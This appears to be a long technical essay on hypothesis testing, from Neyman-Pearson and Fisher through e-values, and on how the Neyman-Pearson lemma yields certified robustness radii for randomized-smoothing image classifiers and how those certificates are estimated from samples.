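Neyman and Pearson called a test a "rule of behavior". They hoped that by following it "we shall not be too often wrong" in the long run, but not that they would know whether any particular hypothesis was true. Neyman later pointed out that the long run can consist of different experiments. By the law of large numbers, a scientist who tests many different hypotheses at the 5 percent level will reject about 5 percent of the true ones.

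Fisher thought this missed the purpose of a test in science. He argued that a researcher wants to learn from the data at hand, while a rule for accepting and rejecting suits tasks such as inspecting goods. He called the long-run calculation "absurdly academic", arguing that no scientist rejects hypotheses at the same fixed level every year and in all circumstances. He also objected that the probability of a miss cannot be calculated, because it depends on an unknown alternative, and that failing to contradict a hypothesis does not prove it.

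Some of this criticism was unfair, because Neyman and Pearson never recommended a standard level, whereas Fisher had called 5 percent usual and convenient. Lehmann quotes a 1978 letter in which Pearson told Neyman that the idea of controlling the first kind of error would not have come so readily without the percentage tables in Fisher's 1925 book. Fisher's point about the unknown alternative is correct, but people can still calculate power for the alternatives they care about, and need to in order to decide how much data to collect.

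The objection about the purpose of a test is harder to dismiss. Pearson partly conceded it in 1955, when he wrote that he and Neyman had always regarded a test in scientific inquiry as "a means of learning", and that "inductive behaviour" was Neyman's field rather than his. Even Neyman sometimes used the language of evidence. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) quotes him as preferring the phrase "no evidence against H is found" to "do not reject H".

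### Two instruments and a coin

Cox gave an example in which good long-run performance conflicts with a sensible reading of the data. A fair coin decides whether a precise or an imprecise instrument will measure an unknown quantity, and the experimenter knows which one was used. Cox left the numbers general, so suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 10, and the quantity is 0 under the null and 10 under the alternative.

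The lemma's test applies a single likelihood-ratio threshold, about 2.2, to both instruments, whereas the obvious test allows 5 percent false alarms on each.

| | Most powerful 5% test | 5% on each instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, precise instrument | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Cutoff, imprecise instrument | 12.8 | 16.4 |
| False alarms, precise instrument | 2 in 10 million | 5% |
| False alarms, imprecise instrument | 10% | 5% |
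| Overall power | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The precise instrument separates 0 from 10 almost perfectly, so allowing more false alarms with it would add almost no power. The most powerful test therefore puts nearly all of its allowed false alarms on the imprecise instrument.

The imbalance reverses if the alternative is a value of 1, because the imprecise instrument's readings then have almost the same distribution under both hypotheses. The most powerful 5 percent test has a false-alarm rate of 10 percent on the precise instrument and practically zero on the imprecise one. Its overall power is 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate on each instrument.

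Now suppose the alternative is 10 again, the coin picks the imprecise instrument, and the reading is 14. The most powerful test rejects the null at a stated size of 5 percent, although on this instrument it rejects a true null 10 percent of the time. The stated size is lower because the coin might have picked the other instrument, which almost never gives false alarms. Cox considered that possibility irrelevant once we know which instrument produced the reading. He wrote that the most powerful test is "surely no good" if the aim is "what we can learn from the data that we have".

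His remedy is to calculate size and power only for the instrument actually used. More generally, he follows Fisher in conditioning on what Fisher called an ancillary statistic, a part of the data, like the result of the coin toss, whose distribution is the same whatever the unknown quantity is. Such a statistic therefore carries no information about that quantity by itself, but it may show how informative the rest of the data are.

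Lehmann still thinks the unconditional test can be appropriate. A factory inspecting thousands of batches may care only about its total number of errors, in which case the extra power is worth having. A scientist interpreting one result should condition. In Lehmann's view, the tester must first choose the frame of reference, the real or imagined series of repetitions to which the probabilities refer. Size and power have no meaning until the frame is chosen, and the lemma then gives the best test within it. He admits that there are no clear general principles for choosing the frame, which he calls a fundamental gap in the theory.

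Even with conditioning, a test with a size of 5 percent on each instrument rejects 0 when the precise one reads 2, although that reading is about ten trillion times as probable if the true value is 0 as if it is 10. Rejecting 0 is reasonable if the true value might be anything above zero, but not if 0 and 10 are the only candidates. In that case, the experimenter would need to choose a much smaller size for the precise instrument.

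### Evidence without error rates

A more radical response is to stop using error rates to measure evidence. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence that data provide about an unknown quantity depends only on how probable each possible value of that quantity makes the observed data, so results that could have occurred but didn't are irrelevant.

An example from Cox shows why this is attractive. One null hypothesis gives the values 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Another gives the values 0 to 4 probabilities of 0.75, 0.15, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. The alternative is the same in both cases and makes large values more likely. Suppose we observe a 2. The probability of a value at least that large is 0.05 under the first null and 0.10 under the second, so a 5 percent test rejects only the first. Both nulls give 2 the same probability, so the results differ only because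 of the values 3 and 4, which did not occur.

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two ideas that many statisticians already accepted. One is that the evidence depends only on a summary that keeps all the information about the unknown quantity. The other is that if a coin selects the experiment, the evidence depends only on the experiment performed, which is the lesson many people draw from the example of the two instruments. If the argument is right, conditioning on the instrument for reasons of evidence leads toward abandoning size altogether. The argument remains disputed. Birnbaum had rejected the second idea in that form by 1969, and Mayo has argued that the 1962 reasoning is flawed.

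For two simple hypotheses, the likelihood principle gives the same ranking of outcomes as the lemma. It also avoids the question of whether to condition on the instrument, because, as Cox notes, the likelihood ratio is the same either way. But it does not link the ranking to error rates. Cox saw a conflict between the logical advantages of the ratio and the wish for numbers with a clear practical meaning, and he did not claim to have resolved it.

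### Levels chosen after seeing the data

Recent work on e-values brings the two closer together. It starts from the common mistake of choosing a test's level after seeing the data. Suppose an epidemiologist runs a trial without fixing a level in advance. Her p-value, the probability under the null of a result at least as extreme as hers, is 0.01, so she reports a rejection at the 1 percent level. Had it been 0.05, she would have reported 5 percent. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) point out in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that if she would do this for every p-value up to 0.10, her false-alarm rate is 10 percent, whatever level she reports.

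Grünwald shows what this does to decisions. Health officials can do nothing, vaccinate everyone over 60, vaccinate everyone over 40 or vaccinate the whole population. If the vaccine is not effective enough, these actions cost 0, 20, 100 and 500 units, and the officials want the expected cost in that case to be at most 1. With only the first two actions they could vaccinate when the p-value is at most 0.05, since 20 times 0.05 is 1. It seems natural to extend this by taking the most drastic action whose cost times the p-value is at most 1. But the expected cost is then

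(0.05 − 0.01) · 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) · 100 + 0.002 · 500 = 2.6

An e-value is a number computed from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null. Large values are evidence against the null. If the officials take the most drastic action whose loss does not exceed the e-value, their average loss under the null is also at most 1. This holds even if someone draws up the list of actions after seeing the data. Rejecting the null when the e-value is at least 1/α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for any fixed α.

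For two simple hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is itself an e-value, because its average under the null is

Σ f₀(x) · f₁(x) / f₀(x) ≤ Σ f₁(x) = 1

Nine heads in ten tosses give a ratio of 27 and therefore support rejection at the 3.6 percent level. Ten heads support it at the 0.9 percent level, and eight heads only at the 15 percent level.

Tests based on e-values have less power. For a single normal measurement and a shift of one standard deviation, the likelihood ratio reaches 20 only at a reading of 3.5. A 5 percent test that rejects at that ratio has a power of 0.006, against 0.26 for the most powerful test. The difference is usually smaller. In Grünwald's example of estimating a normal mean, the e-value version of a 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one.

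The most powerful 5 percent test also corresponds to an e-value that equals 20 when the test rejects and 0 when it doesn't. This e-value has the most power possible at the 5 percent level, but it can never support a rejection at 1 percent, however strong the data are. Chugg and colleagues show that the Neyman-Pearson lemma is the special case of their theory in which the level is fixed in advance.

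One replacement for the false-alarm rate counts a rejection at level α as 1/α and no rejection as 0, and requires an average of at most 1 under the null. *Axioms for validity* (Koning, 2026) shows that this is the only criterion that meets three requirements. First, whether a procedure is valid depends only on how often it reports each decision under the null. Second, validity keeps its usual meaning when the level is fixed. Third, if a random draw unrelated to the data picks the level, the result is valid if the test is valid at every level that might be drawn, and invalid if it is invalid at every one. A procedure that uses the 5 percent level when the p-value is at most 0.05 and the 10 percent level otherwise fails the criterion, because its average is 0.05/0.05 + 0.05/0.10 = 1.5.

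P-values violate the corresponding requirement, in a way similar to Cox's coin example. Koning describes two invalid p-values. Under the null, the first is at most 0.01 with probability 0.02, and the second is at most 0.05 with probability 0.08. If a fair coin decides which one to report, the reported number is a valid p-value, even though both of the original p-values are invalid. This cannot happen with e-values, because if two of them each have an expected value above 1 under the null, so does any random choice between them.

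For the two instruments, the likelihood ratio averages 1 under the null on each instrument separately, so the guarantee holds with or without conditioning. Rejecting when the ratio is at least 20 puts the cutoffs at 5.3 and 35. Both false-alarm rates are then far below 5 percent, but overall power falls from 0.69 to 0.50 because the imprecise instrument almost never detects anything.

A rejection at a reported level of 1 percent still doesn't mean that at most 1 percent of such rejections are wrong. Grünwald stresses that this stronger claim needs trustworthy priors, as it did with the drawer of coins. Statisticians began to develop e-values systematically only in 2019, and for some common regression models Grünwald knew of none that were both quick to compute and competitive in power with the classical tests.

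## From the most powerful test to a robustness certificate

Statisticians use the Neyman-Pearson lemma to find the best test. A robustness certificate relies instead on the lemma's guarantee that no other test does better. Because the base classifier is itself a test, this guarantee limits how much an alteration to the input can change its answers.

### The argument for two classes

Suppose a base classifier sorts pictures into cats and trucks, and the smoothed classifier returns whichever label the base classifier is more likely to give a noisy copy of the picture. The noise is Gaussian: each pixel value has added to it an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The original picture is x, a list of pixel values. The attacker's changes to those values are δ, and ‖δ‖ is their Euclidean length. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues has five premises.

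1. *Known noise.* The defender adds the noise and knows its distribution. A noisy copy of the original is a draw from N(x, σ²I), and a noisy copy of the altered picture is a draw from N(x + δ, σ²I), where σ²I stands for independent noise of variance σ² on each value. For any fixed δ these are two simple hypotheses.
2. *A yes-or-no answer.* On a noisy picture z, the base classifier answers "truck" with some probability φ(z). For an ordinary network φ(z) is either 0 or 1, but it may be anything in between. This makes φ a test function, with "truck" as the choice of the alternative.
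3. *A floor under the clean probability.* On noisy copies of the original, the base classifier answers "cat" with probability at least p_A, and p_A is above one half.
4. *No other information.* The certificate has to hold for every base classifier that meets this floor, however strange its behaviour elsewhere.
5. *A majority decides.* The smoothed classifier returns "cat" for the altered picture if the base classifier answers "cat" on more than half of all its possible noisy copies.

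The base classifier answers "truck" on noisy copies of the original with probability at most 1 − p_A, so its size as a test is at most 1 − p_A. Its power is the probability that it answers "truck" on noisy copies of the altered picture. By the lemma, this cannot exceed the power of the most powerful test of size 1 − p_A. Therefore

probability of "cat" after the alteration ≥ 1 − power of the best test of size 1 − p_A

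If the right-hand side is above one half, the smoothed classifier still returns "cat".

The right-hand side is also the lowest value possible, because the most powerful test is a base classifier that satisfies the premises. It outputs "cat" with probability exactly p_A on noisy copies of the original. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) intuitively describes this least robust model as one that outputs "cat" on noisy pictures that are likely around the original and unlikely around the altered version. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) states the lemma as a minimisation over all classifiers, for noise whose likelihood ratio has no ties. Gaussian noise meets that condition.

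In this argument, only the calculation of the best power depends on the noise being Gaussian. If the four outcomes A to D from the lemma's example were the only possible noisy pictures, a base classifier with a clean probability of 0.90 would be a test of size 0.10. The best power at that size is 0.50, so the probability of "cat" could fall to 0.50 and there would be no certificate.

The premise of known noise also requires the attacker to choose δ before the defender draws the noise, although the attacker may know the network and the noise level. This is easy to arrange for a single photograph. But when a program acts step by step, such as one that plays a game, the attacker can base the alteration at one step on what happened at earlier ones. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the noisy inputs over the whole game may then no longer follow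 a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, even if the noise at each step did. The paper proves an adaptive version of the lemma for this case.

### The radius for Gaussian noise

For the two Gaussian distributions, the likelihood ratio of a noisy picture z is

f₁(z) / f₀(z) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

Here δ·(z − x) means multiplying each pixel's change by the same pixel's noise and adding up the products. Dividing this sum by ‖δ‖ gives a number t, which measures how far z lies from the original in the direction of the attack. Everything else in the formula is constant, so the ratio rises with t, and the best test returns "truck" when t exceeds a cutoff. The worst base classifier therefore divides the space of all pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. It returns "cat" on one side, a region called a half-space, and "truck" on the other.

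Only t matters now, and its distribution is simple. It is N(0, σ²) for noisy copies of the original and N(‖δ‖, σ²) for noisy copies of the altered picture. This is the earlier problem of two normal distributions with a shifted mean, for which the best power at size α is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting α = 1 − p_A and using the symmetry of the normal curve, Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), gives

lowest probability of "cat" = 1 − Φ(‖δ‖/σ − Φ⁻¹(p_A)) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

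Φ is above one half exactly when its argument is positive, so "cat" is safe whenever

‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. The worst classifier's boundary lies at this distance from the original input. An alteration of length 0.5 toward the boundary moves the centre of the noise to within 0.14 of it, or 0.28 standard deviations, which leaves "cat" with a probability of 0.61. An alteration of length 0.64 puts the centre on the boundary, and the vote is tied.

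| Length of the alteration | Lowest probability of "cat" (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.24 |

With the same noise, a p_A of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, and 0.999 gives 1.55. The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, because Gaussian noise can reach any picture, so a classifier that returns "cat" with probability 1 under that noise must return it for practically every picture. Doubling σ doubles the radius if p_A stays the same, but p_A usually falls under heavier noise.

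A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and noise with a σ of 0.5 typically moves it a distance of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius in the example. But nearly all of that movement is at right angles to the attack and does nothing to hide it. Along the attack, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) bases a short proof of the formula on this fact. The proof reduces the problem to one dimension, the direction of the attack, and finds the worst function of position along it.

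The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues show this with a classifier that averages each two-by-two block of pixels and then applies a classifier made for the smaller picture. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the large picture can take twice the noise at the same p_A and gets twice the radius. The gain is smaller than it sounds, because changing every pixel by the same amount also produces a change twice as long in a picture twice as wide and twice as high.

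### A whole ball of attacks

The attacker can choose any δ up to a certain length, so the alternative is composite. No uniformly most powerful test exists, for the same reason that no test was best against means on both sides of zero.

The certificate does not need such a test, because it only needs a limit on power. For each alteration δ, the lemma limits the power of every base classifier, including the one the defender actually uses. The defender's classifier therefore satisfies all of these limits at once, even though the hypothetical worst-case classifier differs from one alteration to the next. Since the noise has the same spread in every direction, the limit depends on the length of δ but not its direction. The limit gets worse as δ gets longer, so one calculation at the edge of the ball covers every alteration inside it.

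Because there is no uniformly most powerful test, the certificate is pessimistic in most directions. For the classifier in the example that is worst for an alteration of length 0.5, an attack of that length straight at the boundary cuts the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.61, one parallel to the boundary leaves it at 0.90, and one directly away from the boundary raises it to 0.99. But without more information about the classifier, the defender doesn't know which direction is dangerous.

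### Why the radius cannot be larger

Cohen and colleagues also prove that their certificate is tight. For every alteration longer than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), some base classifier has the required clean probability, yet its smoothed version changes its answer. One example is the worst-case classifier, whose flat boundary is at right angles to the alteration. The alteration lowers its probability of "cat" below one half. So without knowing more about the classifier, the alterations we can certify are exactly those in a ball of radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

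For linear classifiers the radius is exact in a stronger sense. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and compares it with a threshold, so its boundary is flat. Let D be the distance from the picture to the boundary. Noise changes the answer only if it carries the picture more than D towards the boundary, which gives p_A = Φ(D/σ). The certified radius is then

σ Φ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D

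For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius equals the picture's true distance from the decision boundary, whatever the noise level. Smoothing leaves this classifier's answers unchanged, because a noisy copy of the picture usually lands on the same side of the boundary as the original. An attacker who moves the picture just beyond the certified radius in the right direction will therefore succeed.

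Other classifiers can be much safer than their certificates. Cohen and colleagues construct cases in which no change to the input alters the smoothed answer, yet the certified radius is as close to zero as one likes. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the base classifier returns "truck" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "cat" everywhere else. At an input of zero, the probability of "cat" is 0.54, so the certified radius is only 0.10. But moving the input in either direction makes the noisy input land in the "truck" interval less often, so the smoothed classifier returns "cat" for every input and its true radius is infinite. The certified radius is small because it depends only on the probability of 0.54, which a half-space classifier with its boundary 0.10 away would also give.

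### Two looser arguments

Two groups had already proved guarantees for the same smoothed classifier from the same information. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of 0.20, that of Li and colleagues gives 0.52, and the lemma gives 0.64. Cohen and colleagues derive both earlier formulas in a common notation, which shows where the earlier arguments are looser.

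Lecuyer and colleagues used differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a database without revealing whether it contains any particular person. The method is to add enough noise that changing one record hardly changes the distribution of the published result. Here the picture takes the place of the database and the alteration takes the place of the changed record. For any β between 0 and 1, the theory guarantees that

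probability of an answer before ≤ e^β · probability after + γ, where γ = 1.25 exp(−σ²β²/(2‖δ‖²))

The same inequality holds with "before" and "after" exchanged. Applying it one way to "cat" and the other way to "truck" shows that "cat" keeps its majority if

p_A > e^(2β) (1 − p_A) + γ (1 + e^β)

One then picks the β that certifies the longest alteration. In the example, this β is about 0.95. Because β cannot exceed 1, the certified radius is never more than 0.57σ, even for a base classifier that always answers "cat".

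Li and colleagues used Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, each based on the average of some power of their likelihood ratio. For the two distributions of noisy pictures, the divergence of order a is a‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Running a classifier on the pictures cannot increase this divergence, by a standard result of information theory. Turning a 90 percent majority for "cat" into a minority requires at least a certain divergence between the two distributions of answers. If the alteration δ is too small to produce that much, "cat" keeps its majority.

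The radii differ because differential privacy describes the two clouds by a pair of constants, β and γ, and Rényi divergence describes them by an average, while the lemma uses the likelihood ratio at every point. The half-space classifier reaches the lemma's limit, so no other inequality could prove a radius larger than 0.64 from the same premises.

### The certificate as a limit on slope

The same result can be stated without tests. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier outputs "cat" on a noisy copy of x. Salman, Yang and colleagues prove in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ for any base classifier. Cohen and colleagues also credit Levine, Singla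 and Feizi (2019) with the result, whose *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* is about protecting explanations of a network's decisions from attack.

In the example, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) starts at 1.28 and can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance. It reaches zero, where the vote is tied, after a distance of 0.64 at the earliest. The agreement with the lemma is no coincidence. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides of the lemma's bound gives

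Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ

Because this holds for any two pictures, in either order, it is the Lipschitz property itself.

Salman and colleagues prove it by finding which base classifier makes p change fastest at a given point, for a given value of p. It is again a half-space. Any other classifier labels some noisy pictures "cat" but not others that lie further in the chosen direction, and swapping those labels makes the slope steeper. This is the shopping argument behind the lemma, applied to an infinitely small change.

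The transformation by Φ⁻¹ makes the certified radius much larger. The probability p(x) is also Lipschitz, with a constant that the paper bounds by about 0.80/σ, but that bound alone would certify a radius of only 0.25 in the example and no more than 0.63σ for any classifier. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the lemma's version to base classifiers that return a score instead of a yes or no. This extension takes little extra work because a test function may take any value between 0 and 1.

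This second form connects smoothing to a rival way of making certificates. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks built so that their Lipschitz constant L is known in advance. If the winning class leads the next one by a margin M, the answer cannot change within a distance of M/(√2 L) from the input, and finding M takes only one run of the network. The margin of an ordinary network gives no such guarantee. On one small picture, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 that vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. Smoothing gets its Lipschitz constant from averaging over the noise, so it can start from any network, but it has to run that network very many times.

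### Certified accuracy on photographs

A classifier that always answers "cat" has an infinite certified radius but is useless, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. For ImageNet, the two main results of 2019 were as follows.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
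|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 20% |

Each figure comes from the best model for that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a column. With a σ of 0.5, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues was right on 57 percent of unaltered photographs, and its certified accuracy was 46 percent at radius 0.5, 29 percent at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.0. It was zero at 2.0 because they used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, which at this noise level can certify a radius of at most about 1.9, even if the base classifier gives the same answer on every copy.

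Salman and colleagues kept the same certificate and raised p_A by changing how the base classifier was trained. They searched for alterations to pictures that fool the smoothed classifier, then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43 to 58 percent, and to 63 percent with additional training data. Their CIFAR-10 models had higher certified accuracy than the accuracy the earlier models achieved when Salman and colleagues attacked them.

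A radius of 0.5 is still modest. If an attacker spreads the alteration evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, each color value changes by only about a third of a step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Certifying against a change of one full step in every value would take a radius of about 1.5.

The more recent gains have also come mainly from better base classifiers. The premises allow a defender to clean up each noisy copy before classifying it, because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain the usual method, which takes its denoiser from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise. The defender can then use a classifier that never saw a noisy picture in training. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025)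 uses one such classifier, which is right on 88.6 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

A bad denoiser cannot invalidate the certificate, but it can lower p_A. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that a one-step denoiser misestimates the noise and produces images unlike the classifier's training images, and that the discrepancy grows with σ. They searched for noise that made this error most harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They report the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 at the time.

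Certified accuracy can rise while ordinary accuracy falls. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, classifying each noisy copy by a majority vote over five denoised versions, instead of using just one, raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. The paper explains that voting concentrates the answers on the leading class. For easy pictures, this pushes p_A closer to 1, where the radius grows fastest.

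*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger numbers, for alterations measured by the sum of the absolute changes instead of Euclidean distance. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86 percent at radius 0.5 and 81 percent at radius 3, while the best earlier methods in its comparison reached 70 and 29 percent. These figures need more caution than the others because the method calculates the effect of the noise by treating the network as linear near each picture. If that approximation overstates p_A, the lemma gives no guarantee at the stated radius.

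Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant have also improved. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8 percent over earlier ones. These networks also need much less computation to certify than smoothing does. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures by smoothing, with 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

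Smoothing still has the advantage of working with any model. The attention layers in transformers, the design behind most large models, are not Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with a built-in Lipschitz constant that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images. Certificates that don't use sampling can also be wrong if the program that computes them has errors, even when the underlying theorem is correct. Brau and colleagues describe one such program, which certified 98 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded more often than the certificates allowed.

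## Estimating the certificate from samples

The certificate assumes a known lower bound on the clean probability p_A. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, because that would require knowing how the network labels every possible noisy copy of the picture. The defender has to estimate p_A from a random sample of noisy copies.

A certificate in practice therefore combines a theorem with a statistical estimate. The lemma holds for every base classifier whose clean probability is at least p_A, and it uses no data, so it has no error rate. The estimate of p_A comes from samples and can be wrong. An unlucky sample may make the estimate too high, and the defender then calculates too large a radius even though the formula is correct.

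### Predicting, or declining to

Even an answer without a radius needs an estimate. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run the base classifier on n noisy copies and count the answers.
2. Take the two most frequent classes.
3. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have split the votes between these two classes so unevenly. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

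With 100 copies, an α of 0.001 and votes for only two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes to pass the test. A 2019 theorem by Hung and Fithian shows that the test remains valid even though the two classes are picked after seeing the counts, so the probability of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer is at most α.

On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12 percent of pictures with 100 copies, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65 to 69 percent, because the smoothed classifier was wrong on most of the pictures where the procedure abstained with 100 copies. A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000.

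An attacker can force abstentions, since the certificate guarantees "cat" only a majority, which may be narrow. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. An alteration of length 0.60 can lower the probability of "cat" to 0.53. The true answer is still "cat", but 100 noisy copies will give it the 67 votes it needs less than one time in a hundred. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a margin. If "cat" must keep a probability of 0.75, the radius shrinks to 0.30, and within it 100 copies yield an answer at least about 97 percent of the time.

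### Certifying a radius

The certification procedure uses two separate samples.

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as a guess at the top class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the guessed class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the probability of that class.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius, σΦ⁻¹ of the bound. Otherwise abstain.

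The fresh sample matters because the winning class may owe part of its lead to luck, in which case reusing the same votes would make the bound too high. A wrong guess in step 1 is usually harmless. Any class other than the top one has probability at most one half, so the procedure can certify it only if the bound in step 3 fails.

The bound comes from a 1934 paper by Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson, published a year after the lemma. Suppose k of n copies get the guessed class. For each candidate value p, calculate the probability of a count of k or more if p were the true probability. Discard the candidates for which this is at most α. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the smallest value left:

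lower bound = inf { p : P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) > α }

Each discarded candidate is a null hypothesis that a one-sided test of size at most α has rejected. The bound is one-sided because only an overestimate of p_A can invalidate the guarantee. With α = 0.001, the bound is at or below the true probability in at least 99.9 percent of samples.

The table shows the effect of sample size when σ is 0.5. With p_A known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.64.

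| Noisy copies | Lower bound if 90% answer "cat" | Certified radius | Radius if all answer "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

The last column is a ceiling. If all n copies get the same answer, a candidate p gives that result probability pⁿ, so the lower bound is α^(1/n) and the radius is

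σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.81σ, however large the true radius is. More copies raise this limit very slowly. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous answers, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used a single graphics card to certify each image from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

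The procedure also has to estimate p_A as a share of all noisy copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits AuditVotes, a defence whose released code discards low-confidence answers before counting the votes, so the share of "cat" among the remaining answers is not p_A. Suppose the code discards half of all answers and 90 percent of the rest are "cat". Then only 45 percent of noisy copies yield a counted vote for "cat", and 5 percent yield one for "truck". With σ = 0.5, an alteration of length 0.38 can tie the vote, whereas putting 0.9 into the formula would give a radius of 0.64.

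### What the 99.9 percent covers

The confidence level applies to one run of the procedure on one picture. Before the defender draws the noise, the run has at most a 0.1 percent chance of producing a false certificate. As with any test of fixed size, this does not give the probability that a certificate already issued is true.

The 99.9 percent confidence applies to each certificate separately, not to a whole test set. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures, and if each run had the full 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate, the chance of at least one among the 500 would be 39 percent. The real chance is probably much lower, because an overestimate of p_A makes a certificate false only if the network is also close to the worst case allowed by the lemma. Dividing α by 500 gives 99.9 percent confidence that all 500 certificates hold, and lowers the largest radius that can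 be certified only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

For the share of pictures that are truly both correct and robust, Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that needs no change to α. If the procedure correctly certifies a share s of m pictures at a given radius, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true share is at least

(1/(1 − α)) · [ s − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ]

With m = 500 and both α and ρ at 0.001, the formula lowers the 49 percent they report on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 48 percent. They considered the difference negligible and reported the uncorrected shares.

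The certificate also covers only the ideal smoothed classifier, which nobody can compute exactly. In practice, the defender runs the prediction procedure on each input image, and that procedure can abstain or, with probability up to its own α, return the wrong class.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed sample of 100,000 copies is often larger than necessary. When testing whether a picture is safe at one particular radius, ten copies may be enough to show that certification is hopeless. In a close case 100,000 may be too few, and the defender cannot simply draw more and test again, because the first test has used up the allowed error probability. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solves both problems with confidence sequences, which give an interval after every observation. With probability at least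 1 − α, all of the intervals contain the true value, so the defender can check the interval after every copy and stop at any time.

One construction updates the interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and gives that update an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities sum to at most α.

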